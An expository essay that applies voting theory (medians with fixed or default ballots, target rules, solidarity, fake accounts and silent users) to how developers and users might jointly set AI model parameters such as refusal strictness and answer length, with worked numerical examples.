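If a strategyproof rule need not treat users alike, it needs a fixed ballot for every possible group of users. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, found that every strategyproof rule that can return any value on the dial has this form. Moulin had expressed such rules with a formula that Weymark calls the min–max form. Write a(S) for the fixed ballot of group S. Then

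result = the lowest value, over all groups S, of max(a(S), the highest peak in S).

The fixed ballot a(S) is the result when all members of a group S report 0 and everyone else reports 10, so it measures how far the group can pull the dial down against everyone else's wishes. If all members of S report a(S) or less, the result cannot exceed a(S), whatever the others report. A larger group never has a higher fixed ballot than a smaller group within it.

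In one example, a business operator and one employee share a refusal dial. Together they can bring it down to 0, so the pair's fixed ballot is 0. The empty group's fixed ballot is 10, so there is no ceiling. The fixed ballot is 3 for the operator alone and 7 for the employee alone.

| Operator's peak | Employee's peak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
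| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Between 3 and 7, the operator gets the setting she asks for. Outside that range, she needs the employee's support. If she wants 9 and the employee wants 4, she gets 7, but if the employee wants 8, she gets 8. Neither can gain by misreporting. Widening the operator's range to the whole dial would make her a dictator, which is roughly how current workplace products work.

Other fixed ballots can give particular people a veto. Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* gives an example with three voters and a dial that runs from 1 to 4. The dial rises only as far as the first two voters both want, and the third voter has no influence. Reports of 3, 3 and 1 give 3, and reports of 1, 4 and 4 give 1. A company might use a rule like this to require both the operator and a staff representative to agree to any increase in strictness.

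The drawback of letting users count differently is that the rule needs many more fixed ballots. Nine users who count equally need ten, because only the size of a group matters. If each may count differently, the rule needs one for each of the 512 possible groups of users. Few people would want to read or negotiate such a rule before voting.

Counting the operator's ballot several times is much simpler, and the min–max form covers it. Suppose an operator with peak 7 joins the nine users and her ballot counts four times. The median of the thirteen ballots is then 7. Four default ballots at 7 would give the same result. But if the operator later changed her ballot to 2, the dial would fall to 2, whereas with default ballots it would stay at 7 until enough users changed their reports or the developer rewrote the rule.

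## How much power default ballots give the developer

Two default ballots at 7 raise the nine users' result from 4, their own median, to 6. Four default ballots raise it to 7, although six of the nine users want a lower setting. By choosing the number of default ballots, a developer decides how large a majority must be to overrule it. Applying this to AI settings is still an inference, because the economists who worked it out were studying public goods, taxes and legislatures.

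### When the default stands

Suppose n users vote and the developer adds k default ballots at d, where k is smaller than n and n + k is odd. The median is then ballot number m, counting from either end, with

m = (n + k + 1) / 2.

For the median to fall below d, at least m ballots must be below d. All the default ballots are at d, so those m must come from users. The same is true for the median to rise above d. The default therefore stands unless at least m users have peaks strictly on the same side of it.

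If at least m users do have peaks below d, the lowest m ballots all belong to users, and the median is the m-th lowest user peak. Call this value H. If at least m users have peaks above d, the median is the m-th highest user peak, L. Since m is more than half of n, L is never above H. So

- if d is below L, the result is L;
- if d is between L and H, the result is d;
- if d is above H, the result is H.

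The result is the default if it lies between L and H, and otherwise whichever of L and H is closer to the default. The table shows this for the nine users with peaks 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a default of 7.

| Default ballots (k) | Users needed to move the dial (m) | Interval from L to H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 only | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 to 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 to 8 | 7 |
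| 8 | 9 | 1 to 9 | 7 |

Six of the nine users have peaks below 7. They can move the setting below the default of 7 when there are two default ballots, but not when there are four. In general, the default stands if the developer has more ballots than the larger side's lead over all the other users. Here six users against three is a lead of three, so three ballots would not guarantee the default. Four is the smallest number that would, and it also keeps n + k odd.

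The row for two ballots also shows that a side can have enough votes to move the setting without getting the value most of its members want. A two-thirds vote for a constitutional amendment usually adopts the whole amendment. Six users out of nine, also two-thirds, move the dial only from 7 to 6, because just five of them want it below 6. Default ballots make it harder to leave the default, and each further step away from it requires just as many users.

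When the number of users is even, k must be odd, and one default ballot is enough to break ties. The result is the default if it lies between the two middle peaks. Otherwise, it is the middle peak nearer the default. Few users would have reason to object to such a limited use of a default.

### Default ballots as a supermajority rule

With 1,001 users and no default ballots, 501 users can change the setting. With 100 default ballots, 551 users are needed. Every two default ballots increase the number of users needed by one.

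For large groups, shares are easier to work with than counts. The default weight c is k/n, so m is close to a share (1 + c)/2 of the users. The default stands if it lies between the (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2 quantiles of user peaks, where a quantile is the value with a given share of the peaks below it. With 100 default ballots and 1,001 users, c is about 0.1, so any default between the 45th and 55th percentiles stands.

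A default weight is therefore equivalent to a supermajority requirement. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, collect real examples of such requirements, which help readers judge how large the weights are.

| Users needed to move the dial, out of 1,001 | Default ballots | Default weight | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 0 | 0 | Simple majority |
| 551 | 100 | 0.10 | 55% majority |
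| 601 | 200 | 0.20 | Three-fifths, as for constitutional changes in France, Greece and Spain |
| 668 | 334 | 0.33 | Two-thirds, as for constitutional changes in Germany and the Netherlands |
| 751 | 500 | 0.50 | Three-quarters, as for some property tax increases in Nebraska |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | Unanimity |

At a weight of one-third, the developer casts one ballot for every three cast by users, or a quarter of the total. Moving the median away from the default then requires more than two-thirds of voting users to want a change in the same direction. A company's guess about answer length is thus about as hard to change as Germany's constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority in parliament to amend. The weight also depends on how many people vote, and counting silent users as ballots for the default could raise it much further.

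Gershkov and colleagues also show that a group can get the same results without using fixed ballots. Their procedure builds on one that the economist Howard Bowen proposed in 1943. The group starts at the status quo and votes on one small change after another until a change fails to get the required majority. Suppose the dial starts at 7 and each step needs six of the nine users' votes. Six users prefer 6 to 7, so the dial moves to 6. Only five prefer 5 to 6, so it stops at 6, the same value that two default ballots produce. If each step needs seven votes, the dial stays at 7. A developer might find this version easier to explain to users, though a single round of ballots is much quicker.

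The required majority can depend on the size of the change. In Nebraska, according to Gershkov and colleagues, the legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority, but it needs three-quarters for larger increases of up to 5%, and anything above that goes to a referendum. A developer could do something similar by spreading its fixed ballots across several values. With nine users and two fixed ballots at each of 0, 6, 8 and 10, five users can move the dial from 7 to 6 or 8, but moving it further takes seven. This design seems sensible where small adjustments are harmless and large ones are risky. If all the default ballots are at one value, moving the dial away from that value takes the same majority whether the move is small or large.

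Political scientists have a similar idea for legislatures. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on Keith Krehbiel's book *Pivotal Politics*, describe a "gridlock interval" of existing policies that nobody can assemble enough votes to change. According to the slides, a moderate status quo is hard to move. A moderate default on a dial is also hard to move. Users can pull an extreme default inward at once, but they can't move a default inside the interval until enough of them change their minds.

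### How far the result can move

The number of default ballots determines how many users must agree, but how far the dial can move depends on how the users' peaks are spread. If all 1,001 users want 4, then L and H are both 4, and 100 default ballots have no effect. If their peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 5.5, so the ballots can shift the result by half a point at most.

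Default ballots can move the median much more easily when users are divided. Suppose 500 users want a refusal strictness of 2 and 501 want 8, so the median is 8. Adding two default ballots brings the total to 1,003 and raises the number needed for a majority from 501 to 502. Neither camp has that many, so any default between 2 and 8 becomes the median. Those two ballots can therefore shift the median by as much as six points.

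With 100 ballots, the default can also make the minority's choice win. If 540 users want 4 and 461 want 8, the plain median is 4. A default of 7 stands, because neither group has the 551 members needed for a majority of the 1,101 ballots. A default of 9 is above every user's preferred setting, so the result is the nearest end of the interval from 4 to 8, which is the minority's choice of 8.

Statisticians have studied the same limit as a problem of bad data. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) bounds how far an adversary can shift a median by contaminating a share ε of the data. The median can move as far as the (1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)) and 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantiles of the clean data, but no further. If the default ballots are the contamination, ε is k/(n + k), and these become the (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2 quantiles again. The limit holds for any contamination, so a developer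 cannot exceed it by spreading its ballots over the dial instead of placing them together. The limit disappears when ε reaches one-half, which is when the developer has as many ballots as the users.

### Who gains and who loses

The developer is the most obvious beneficiary of default ballots. Because the interval always contains the users' median, the result lies between that median and the default. Adding default ballots can therefore move the result closer to the default but never past it. For the nine users and a default of 7, the distance between the result and the default falls from three points to one and then to zero. Ballots beyond the fourth do not change the result for these users, but they help keep it at 7 if some of them later want less.

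Users on the default's side of the median gain too. With two default ballots, the users with peaks 6, 7, 8 and 9 prefer the result of 6 to the plain median of 4. They might not agree on how many ballots the developer should have, since the user with peak 6 gets her favorite setting with two ballots but not with four. The users with peaks 8 and 9 gain from a default of 7 only while the plain median is below 7. If most users later came to want 9, the same ballots would pull the result down.

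The users who lose are those with peaks at the old median or on the side away from the new result, which here means the five with peaks 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. A user whose peak lay between the old and new results could gain or lose.

With an odd number of users, any move away from the plain median leaves more than half of them worse off, because the plain median beats every other value in a majority vote. The change may still be good overall if the minority gains more than the majority loses, but a developer cannot truthfully say that most users wanted it.

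Default ballots can defeat even a majority that agrees on one value. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, notes that among medians with n − 1 fixed ballots, only the plain median always chooses a value that is the favorite of more than half the voters. Suppose five of the nine users want 4 and the other four want 8. With two default ballots at 7, moving the setting takes six users on the same side of 7, so it stays there. That result is no user's favorite, and it is three points from the value the majority wanted.

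There can be good reasons to accept the power that default ballots give the developer. For example, the developer may have safety evidence that the voters lack, or the voters may be unlike the people the model affects.

### The developer's best default

A developer might try to gain more influence from its ballots by predicting how users will vote. It may well be able to, since it can survey users and watch how they change their personal settings. If it knew all nine peaks and had two default ballots, it could set the median to any value from 3 to 6 by making that value the default. With four ballots, it could set the median anywhere from 2 to 7.

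A single user can also move the result only within a range set by the other voters' ballots. Gershkov and colleagues call this range an option set in their 2013 paper. The developer's option set is the interval from L to H, which is usually wider than a user's because the developer casts many ballots at once.

However, knowing the option set does not help the developer choose a better default. Suppose the developer has a single-peaked preference and its favorite value is 7. The argument for honest ballots then applies to it as it does to a single user. A default of 7 produces 7 if the interval contains it and otherwise the end nearest to 7, so the developer does best by placing all the default ballots at its true favorite, whatever the users do.

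A developer that wants a setting of 7 gains nothing by exaggerating its default and risks a worse result. With the nine users and two developer ballots, the median is 6 whether the default is 7 or 10. But if the users turn out to be stricter than expected and the interval runs from 6 to 9, a default of 10 would give 9, while an honest default of 7 would give 7. Splitting the ballots between 7 and 10 does not help either, because no arrangement of k ballots can push the result outside the interval.

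This gives users some reason to believe that the default is the setting the developer wants, as long as the developer cares only about the result. But the developer may also care how the default looks. A company facing a lawsuit or a hearing could announce a default of 9 to look cautious, expecting users' votes to lower the setting to 6.

A developer that can predict users' votes can work out how many default ballots it needs. If it knew that six of the nine users wanted less than 7, it could ask for four ballots instead of eight and call this a compromise. Four would look modest to users, but together with the other three users' votes it would be enough to outvote the six. It would be safer to agree on the default weight for a long period, or for many dials at once, so that nobody can fit it to one expected vote.

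### The target rule

With k = n − 1 default ballots, m equals n, and the dial moves only if every user wants to move it the same way. The dial then moves to the user peak nearest the default. Economists call this a target rule, with the default as its target. This rule protects the default as much as possible without overriding a unanimous vote. With k = n + 1, the dial would always stay at the default.

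For the nine users, the target rule uses eight default ballots. With a target of 7 and the original peaks, the dial stays at 7. If the users with peaks 7, 8 and 9 all came to want 5 instead, the highest peak would be 6, and the dial would move only to 6, even though eight of the nine users would want 5 or less. If eight users wanted 2 and one wanted 9, the dial would stay at 7.

The target rule depends only on the lowest and highest peaks, so nobody has to count the votes in between. It is efficient, and it is strategyproof for the same reason as every other median with fixed ballots. These are small advantages for a rule that lets one user block all the others, and plain medians share most of them. The stronger argument for it comes from research on fairness.

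### Solidarity among users

William Thomson, an economist at the University of Rochester, studied what should happen to a group when one member's preferences change. His principle is that the other members should all be affected in the same direction, or at least that none should gain while another loses. In *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, Thomson (1999) explains that the principle is meant for changes that nobody deserves credit or blame for. If the others did nothing to cause the change, it seems unfair for some of them to gain while others lose.

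The plain median violates this principle. Suppose the user with peak 3 has a bad experience with a made-up answer and now wants 9. The median of the nine users' peaks rises from 4 to 6. The users with peaks 6, 7, 8 and 9 gain, and those with peaks 1, 2, 2 and 4 lose, even though their own preferences did not change.

With a target of 7, her change leaves the dial at 7 and affects nobody. Under a target rule, the dial differs from the target only when all the users' peaks are on one side of it. Suppose the two highest peaks are 6 and 5, so the dial is at 6. If the user with peak 6 comes to want 3, the dial falls to 5 and every other user is better off. If she comes to want 9, it rises to 7 and every other user is worse off.

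Thomson proved that, for three or more people with single-peaked preferences, target rules are the only efficient rules that meet this condition. He first circulated the proof in *The Replacement Principle in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences* (1992), which a journal published the following year. One step of the reasoning shows why there must be a target. Suppose one user wants the dial at 0 and another wants it at 10. Moving it pleases one of them and hurts the other, so a third user's change of mind may not move it. The dial must therefore stay at a fixed value, which is the target.

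*Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Ching and Thomson, 1993) gives a companion result for groups that can grow. Its condition is that newcomers should affect everyone already present in the same direction. If two people who want 9 join the nine users, the plain median rises from 4 to 6, which again helps some of the original nine and hurts the rest. Ching and Thomson found that the efficient rules meeting their condition are the target rules, with the same target for groups of every size.

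The number of people using a workplace assistant changes as staff come and go, so a company that wants to keep a target rule cannot fix the number of default ballots. With eight default ballots, nine users must all agree to override the default. If the group grew to 21 users, only 15 would have to agree. To keep requiring unanimity, the company would have to add ballots as the group grew.

Later work has made the result look fairly robust. Klaus and Protopapas (2020), in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*, report that it holds when all users judge values only by their distance from the peak, and that a weaker version of Thomson's condition still leaves only target rules. They also extend the idea to groups that choose a range of values without knowing which value in it each person will get. An assistant whose strictness varies unpredictably between conversations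 might fit this model. The newcomer condition then allows a target range. With a target range of 4 to 7 and users' peaks running from 1 to 6, the group would get 4 to 6. Thomson's condition on changed preferences is stricter and still requires a single value here.

How convincing these results are depends on whether solidarity is a reasonable requirement for a vote. Solidarity is attractive when a group shares a windfall or a burden, but less so when people disagree and the rule is supposed to respond to what they want. Few people think an election is unfair because a swing voter's change of mind pleased one party and upset the other. If a dial has users on both sides of the target, and still does after a user changes their mind, Thomson's condition requires the target to stay where it is. Thomson accepts that the condition can be too strong, and suggests applying it only to some kinds of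 change.

### Users who do not care

A more recent argument for target rules concerns incentives. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) allows some people to have no preference. For an AI setting, this could be, for example, an employee who does not mind how long the assistant's answers are. She still takes part, so the rule must handle her ballot.

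An indifferent user can also help a colleague without making herself worse off. Suppose the user with peak 3 stops caring about the result, and the rule leaves out indifferent users and takes the median of the rest, using the lower middle ballot when there are two. The remaining peaks are 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the result is 4. If she reports 10 instead of indifference, the result rises to 6, which is closer to her colleague's peak of 9.

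De and colleagues call a rule pairwise strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting alone, and no two users can misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose. Strategyproof rules already resist manipulation by groups when every user's preferences have a single peak, so the pairwise condition is stricter only because an indifferent user can misreport to help another without losing anything.

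De and colleagues prove that, with at least three people, the rules that are pairwise strategyproof and can produce every value on the dial are exactly the "target rules with a default". They use "default" differently from how it has been used for AI dials so far. The developer's default d corresponds to their target, the value that stands unless all the users who care want to move the same way. Their default is a separate value that applies only if nobody cares. A developer could set the target at 7 and still choose 5 for that case, since no user would object.

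De and colleagues first show that any rule meeting their conditions must be efficient and depend only on users' peaks. They then consider a vote in which one user wants 0, another wants 10, and a third is indifferent. If the third user could lower the dial by changing her report, she could do so together with the user who wants 0, as a favor to that user. If she could raise it, she could do the same with the user who wants 10. The rule must prevent both, so her ballot cannot affect the result. The result is therefore constant whenever there are users at both ends, whoever they are, and it becomes the target. Finally, they move the two extreme users inward to their actual peaks. The dial stays at the target if the target lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise goes to whichever of those peaks is nearer the target.

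The theorem needs three people for the same reason. With two users, a rule could choose the first user's peak, the second's if the first is indifferent, and 0 if both are. An indifferent first user could help only the second, who already gets her favorite value. With a third user, the first can report the third's peak and take the decision away from the second.

Sidartha Gordon had earlier linked solidarity to resistance to group misreporting in settings where the size of the group can change. De and colleagues' argument is separate because they derive target rules for a group of fixed size without assuming solidarity or efficiency.

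The theorem is not a strong reason to use a target rule on an AI dial, however, because it counts a favor as a manipulation even when the person doing it gains nothing. De and colleagues also prove that if both members of a pair have to gain, every efficient and strategyproof rule passes the test, including the median with the lower middle ballot. Favors among indifferent colleagues seem likely in a workplace, and under the theorem even the smallest gain from one disqualifies a rule. But one favor gives the colleague roughly one extra ballot, which in a group of 1,001 rarely moves a median much unless the users are sharply divided.

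### What unanimity costs

Under the target rule, users become much less likely to move the dial as the group grows. Suppose each user independently has a 1% chance of wanting 7 or more. With nine users, the chance that all of them want less than 7 is about 91%, so the dial will usually move. With 1,001 users, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. In a consumer chatbot, the developer's default would in practice always stand under this rule, even though every user had a vote.

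In a very small group, a veto is easier to defend. Three doctors who share an assistant might reasonably agree that nobody should loosen its refusals unless all three want to. But they would probably want tightening to be easier, and the target rule requires unanimity in both directions. Different fixed ballots could give them this asymmetry. With three users and two fixed ballots, one at 7 and one at 10, the dial falls below 7 only if all three users want it to, but any two can raise it above 7.

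For anything larger, a default weight of 0.2 or 0.33 gives the developer substantial protection against narrow or temporary majorities while leaving users a real chance to overrule it. The vote then loses solidarity and resistance to favors, and the default still leaves a majority worse off whenever it changes the result. That is easier to justify for refusals, where a mistake can hurt people outside the vote, than for verbosity, where a mistake mostly wastes the users' own time.

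The theorems about target rules also give no reason to use the developer's value as the target. They require all n − 1 fixed ballots to be in the same place, but that place can be anywhere on the dial. The target could just as well be the median of last year's vote or a value that an outside panel picked.

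## Silent users and fake accounts

All nine users in the example voted, but many people who share a real dial never will, and some ballots may come from fake accounts. Developers could cite either problem as a reason to add default ballots, though fake accounts are the better reason. The research on both problems covers online communities and public votes, so applying it to AI dials is again an inference.

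### Three ways to count a silent user

A silent user is someone affected by the dial who submits no ballot. Suppose four silent users share the dial with the nine voters, whose peaks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the default is 7. If the developer ignores the four, the median stays at 4. If it counts each of them as a vote for the default, that adds four default ballots and moves the median to 7. The developer could also ask them what they want. If their peaks were 2, 3, 3 and 5, the median of all thirteen would be 3.

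In a large group, the developer could ask a random sample of the silent users and count each answer as several ballots. With 700 voters and 300 silent users, it might ask 60 of the 300 and count each answer five times. A sampled user still does best by answering honestly, because the argument for honesty with one ballot also holds for five identical ballots.

Counting silence as a vote for the default can make the default very hard to change. Let s be the share of all users who are silent. The dial moves only if more than half of all users have reported peaks on the same side of the default, and all of those reports must come from the active users, who make up a share 1 − s. The share of active users needed is therefore more than

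1 / (2(1 − s)).

If 30% of users are silent and count as votes for the default, more than 1/1.4, or about 71%, of active users must vote on the same side of the default to change the setting. If half are silent, even a unanimous vote of the active users only ties with the default votes, so the setting never changes.

| Silent share of all users | Equivalent default weight | Active users needed on one side |
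|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | More than 50% |
| 10% | 0.11 | More than 56% |
| 30% | 0.43 | More than 71% |
| 40% | 0.67 | More than 83% |
| 50% or more | 1 or more | The dial cannot move |

These weights depend on turnout and nobody chooses them, but the developer can influence turnout. If silence counts as a vote for the default, a company gains votes by putting the ballot at the bottom of a settings menu. Governments have also made defaults harder to leave. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes how Chile, where people are organ donors unless they opt out, replaced its opt-out checkbox with a notarized statement.

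Users have no reason to stay silent on purpose if the median counts silence as a vote for the default. When a silent user decides to vote, one ballot moves from the default to her peak, which either leaves the result unchanged or brings it closer to what she wants. Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, call a rule abstention-proof if nobody can get a result she prefers by not voting. The plain median with a fixed tie-break is also abstention-proof.

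### What silence can mean

A developer that counts silence as a vote for the default is treating it as consent, which is risky because people may keep a default they don't prefer. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from experiments on defaults, covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Among the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the option was on average 27 percentage points more popular when it was preselected. If the two groups are otherwise alike, roughly a quarter of people, on balance, take whichever option is preselected, so a developer can't tell which option they prefer from the fact that they kept the default.

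The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that preselecting the option made people less likely to take it. Defaults had more effect on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices. A chatbot setting seems closer to a consumer choice, but that is a guess.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how long people think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) combined four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. Preselecting the desired option helped most when people decided quickly and made little or no difference when they took longer. Someone who never opens the settings page spends no time on the decision, so her silence is probably weak evidence of what she would choose if she thought about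 it.

These studies measure how much a default changes people's choices. They don't show how many people leave a chatbot's settings alone, and companies publish very little about that. OpenAI (2026) gave one related figure when it retired its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure may overstate how widely users accepted the newer default model, because people on the free plan may have had no chance to choose GPT-4o. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had restored it to the menu for paid users. Choosing a model is also a bigger and more visible decision than adjusting a dial.

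There are at least three reasons why a user might stay silent, and each would justify a different treatment.

A user who leaves a setting at its default may be consenting to it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects where people were likely to see them as recommendations, and they cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. A user who keeps the default because she trusts the developer to know how strict a model should be has in effect delegated her vote, and it is reasonable to count her at the default.

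A silent user may not care about the setting. If so, the developer can leave her out of the vote without harming her, although an indifferent user might still vote as a favor to a colleague. Counting her silence as a vote for the default would give the developer a ballot that nobody meant to cast.

A user may also stay silent because she doesn't know there is anything to vote on. If the model refuses her request, she may conclude that it can't answer, without suspecting that a setting made it decline. Her peak could be anywhere, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

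A developer cannot tell from its logs which of these applies. It could learn something by randomly giving new users different defaults, say 4 for half and 7 for the rest. If nearly everyone in both groups kept their default, keeping it could hardly count as a vote for it. Surveying a sample of users is more direct and works whatever the reason for their silence, because those who trust the default can say so and those who had never heard of the setting can learn about it. But some users won't reply, and seeing the default may change the answers of those who do.

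### How fake accounts move a median

Computer scientists call fake or duplicate accounts "sybils". The median's guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting holds only if each person has one ballot. Suppose the user with peak 9 opens two extra accounts and reports 10 from each. There are now eleven ballots, and the median rises from 4 to 6.

In *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra votes under false names. In *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) had studied such rules for choices on a line. The target rule, which moves the dial only by unanimous agreement, is false-name-proof. An extra ballot can only leave the dial where it is or pull it back toward the target. If the dial has moved, the user whose peak is nearest the target already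 has her favorite value, and everyone else wants the dial further from the target, so no voter gains by adding ballots.

The drawback is that the number of ballots for each value stops mattering. Todo, Okada and Yokoo report that if any efficient, false-name-proof rule exists, there is also one that gives every voter an equally good result and depends only on which values received a ballot, not on how many each received. A thousand users who want 2 then count the same as one. Nehama and colleagues warn that on most of the networks of options they study, such rules can choose an option extremely far from almost all the voters. Under the target rule with a target of 7, a single fake account reporting 10 keeps the dial at 7 even if a thousand real users want 2. No voter can get a better result by adding fake accounts under this rule, but an outsider who wants to block change can do so with one.

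### Safety and liveness

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, take a more practical approach. They assume that some fake accounts will get through, set a limit on how many, and look for rules that still work. They ask for two properties:

- A rule is safe if fake accounts cannot change the status quo against the will of the real users.
- A rule has liveness if the real users can change the status quo against the will of the fake accounts.

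A rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe and has no liveness. The difficulty is in getting both.

Shahaf and colleagues show that a yes-or-no vote in which everyone takes part is safe if a proposal needs more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes to pass, where σ is the share of fake accounts. With 10% fake accounts, the threshold is 55%. Even if every fake account supports a proposal that passes, more than 45% of all votes must be real votes in favor. Real users cast 90% of the votes, so a majority of them support the proposal. In the terms used for default ballots, a 55% requirement is a default weight of 0.1, and in general the weight a developer needs equals the share of votes that are fake.

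If the fake accounts oppose the proposal instead, it needs support from about 61% of real users (55 points out of 90). At a fake share of one-third, the proposal would fail even if every real user supported it, so the rule loses liveness.

To use this rule, somebody has to estimate σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If 40 of 400 sampled accounts were fake, the estimate would be 10%, with a margin of about three points, and a careful developer might use 13%. Since a higher estimate gives the default more weight, it would be better for someone outside the company to check the sample.

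Their rule for numerical settings gives the same results as default ballots, but it deletes votes instead of adding them. If the median of all the votes is above the current value, the rule deletes a share σ of the votes from the top, in case those are the fake ones, and takes the median of the rest. If the median is below the current value, it deletes from the bottom. If the new median is no longer on the same side of the current value, the setting stays as it is. For the nine voters, with a current value of 7 and two suspected fakes, the rule would delete the two lowest votes, 1 and 2. The median of the remaining seven is 6, the same as with two default ballots at 7. A developer could therefore explain the rule to users either as adding votes for the default or as ignoring the most extreme votes in the direction of change.

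Shahaf and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule. When enough votes lie on one side of the current value, the dial moves only to the nearest peak on that side. Starting from a default of 10, the nine voters would get 9 under this rule and 6 under the other.

### Adding votes for the silent

All of this assumes that every real user votes. Shahaf and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because the owners of fake accounts have a clear reason to vote and ordinary people often don't. They returned to the problem with Reshef Meir in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022). Their mechanism can be combined with any voting rule. It adds virtual votes for the status quo to the votes people cast, and on a dial these virtual votes are default ballots.

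The number of fixed ballots to add depends on both the fake accounts and the silent users. Suppose 1,000 accounts share a setting: 100 are fake, 300 belong to real users who stay silent, and 600 belong to real users who vote. All the fake accounts vote, so there are 700 votes. The fake share of all accounts, σ, is 10%, and the silent share, μ, is 30%.

For safety, a change may pass only if more than 450 of the 900 real users want it. In the worst case, all the silent users oppose the change and all the fake accounts vote for it. A change with only 450 real supporters then gets 550 votes, and the rule must still reject it. With v virtual votes, a change needs more than half of 700 + v votes to pass, so v must be at least 400, which is the number of silent users plus the number of fake accounts.

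The worst case for liveness is that all the fake accounts vote against a change that the 600 real voters support. For the change to pass, those 600 must be more than half of 700 + v, so v must be below 500.

The number of virtual votes must therefore be at least 400 and less than 500, or between about 57% and 71% of the votes cast. As shares of all accounts, safety requires at least σ + μ, and liveness requires less than 1 − 2σ − μ. There is room between the two only if

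3σ + 2μ < 1.

In this case the left side is 0.9, so both properties are possible, but they make the default hard for users to change. With 400 virtual votes, a change needs more than 550 of the 700 votes, or about 79%. If all the fake accounts oppose it, 551 of the 600 real voters have to support it.

The requirement is much lower if the people who vote are a random sample of the real users. The silent users then split roughly as the voters do, and the developer has to offset only the fake accounts. In the example, 100 virtual votes would be enough for safety, or 14% of the votes cast, and the limit for liveness stays just below 500. The condition for having both becomes

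3σ + μ < 1.

The table gives the numbers for several mixes of 1,000 accounts.

| Fake | Silent | Virtual votes needed for safety, worst case | Needed if voters are a random sample | Liveness requires fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 100 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 100 | 350 | 450 | 100 | 450 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 | 950 | 960 | 10 | 30 |

The rows with 350 silent users and with 200 fake accounts are exactly on the boundary, where 3σ + 2μ equals 1, and they fail in the worst case. With 200 fake and 200 silent accounts, safety needs 400 virtual votes, but then a unanimous vote of the 600 real voters only ties, so the status quo stands. A developer that plans for such a mix has no margin and should assume that it can have only one of the two properties.

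### From a yes-or-no vote to a dial

The same numbers apply to a dial, because taking a median amounts to holding a series of yes-or-no votes at once. For any value below the default, such as 5 when the default is 7, the median is at or below that value only if more than half of the ballots are.

Adding 400 default ballots at 7 to the 700 votes in the example gives 1,100 ballots. For the median to be 5 or lower, more than 550 of them must be at 5 or lower, and none of the default ballots are. At most 100 of the votes at 5 or lower are fake, so more than 450 come from real users. That is a majority of all 900 real users, including the silent ones, so the median of their peaks is also at 5 or lower. This holds for every value, so the dial is safe, meaning that it never moves past the real users' median or in the opposite direction from it.

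Liveness carries over in the same way. If all 600 real voters report 5, more than half of the 1,100 ballots are at 5, so the median is 5 whatever the fake accounts report.

Safety protects whatever value is already in place, so we need a reason to protect that value. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always be able to choose the status quo, since otherwise whoever writes the list of options can rule it out. They repeat an older example in which a plurality vote picks an option even though five of the nine voters would rather have kept the status quo. A dial already lets people vote for the status quo, because the default is one of its values. Giving the default extra votes needs a further justification, which only fake or missing votes provide.

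Users have some reason to keep a value they chose last year, but they may have no such reason to keep a developer's default, which they may never have approved. Shahaf and colleagues protect the current value because, in a vote without one, they see no way to tell whether fake accounts have pushed the median up or down. In a first vote on an AI dial, the developer's default may be the only reference point. After that, the developer could move the default ballots to the result of the latest vote. With two default ballots, the nine voters would move the dial from 7 to 6, and the next vote would start from 6. If their peaks stayed the same, the dial would stay at 6, so repeated votes would not weaken the protection.

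### When 95% of users are silent

In a vote open to all users of a consumer chatbot, turnout could easily be very low. Suppose 95% of accounts are silent and 1% are fake, as in the last row of the table. Then, of every 1,000 accounts, 40 real users and 10 fake accounts vote.

Counting the silent users as votes for the default gives it 950 ballots against 50, so the median stays at the default wherever the other 50 fall. No number of virtual votes can provide both worst-case safety and liveness here, even without fake accounts, because 2μ alone is 1.9.

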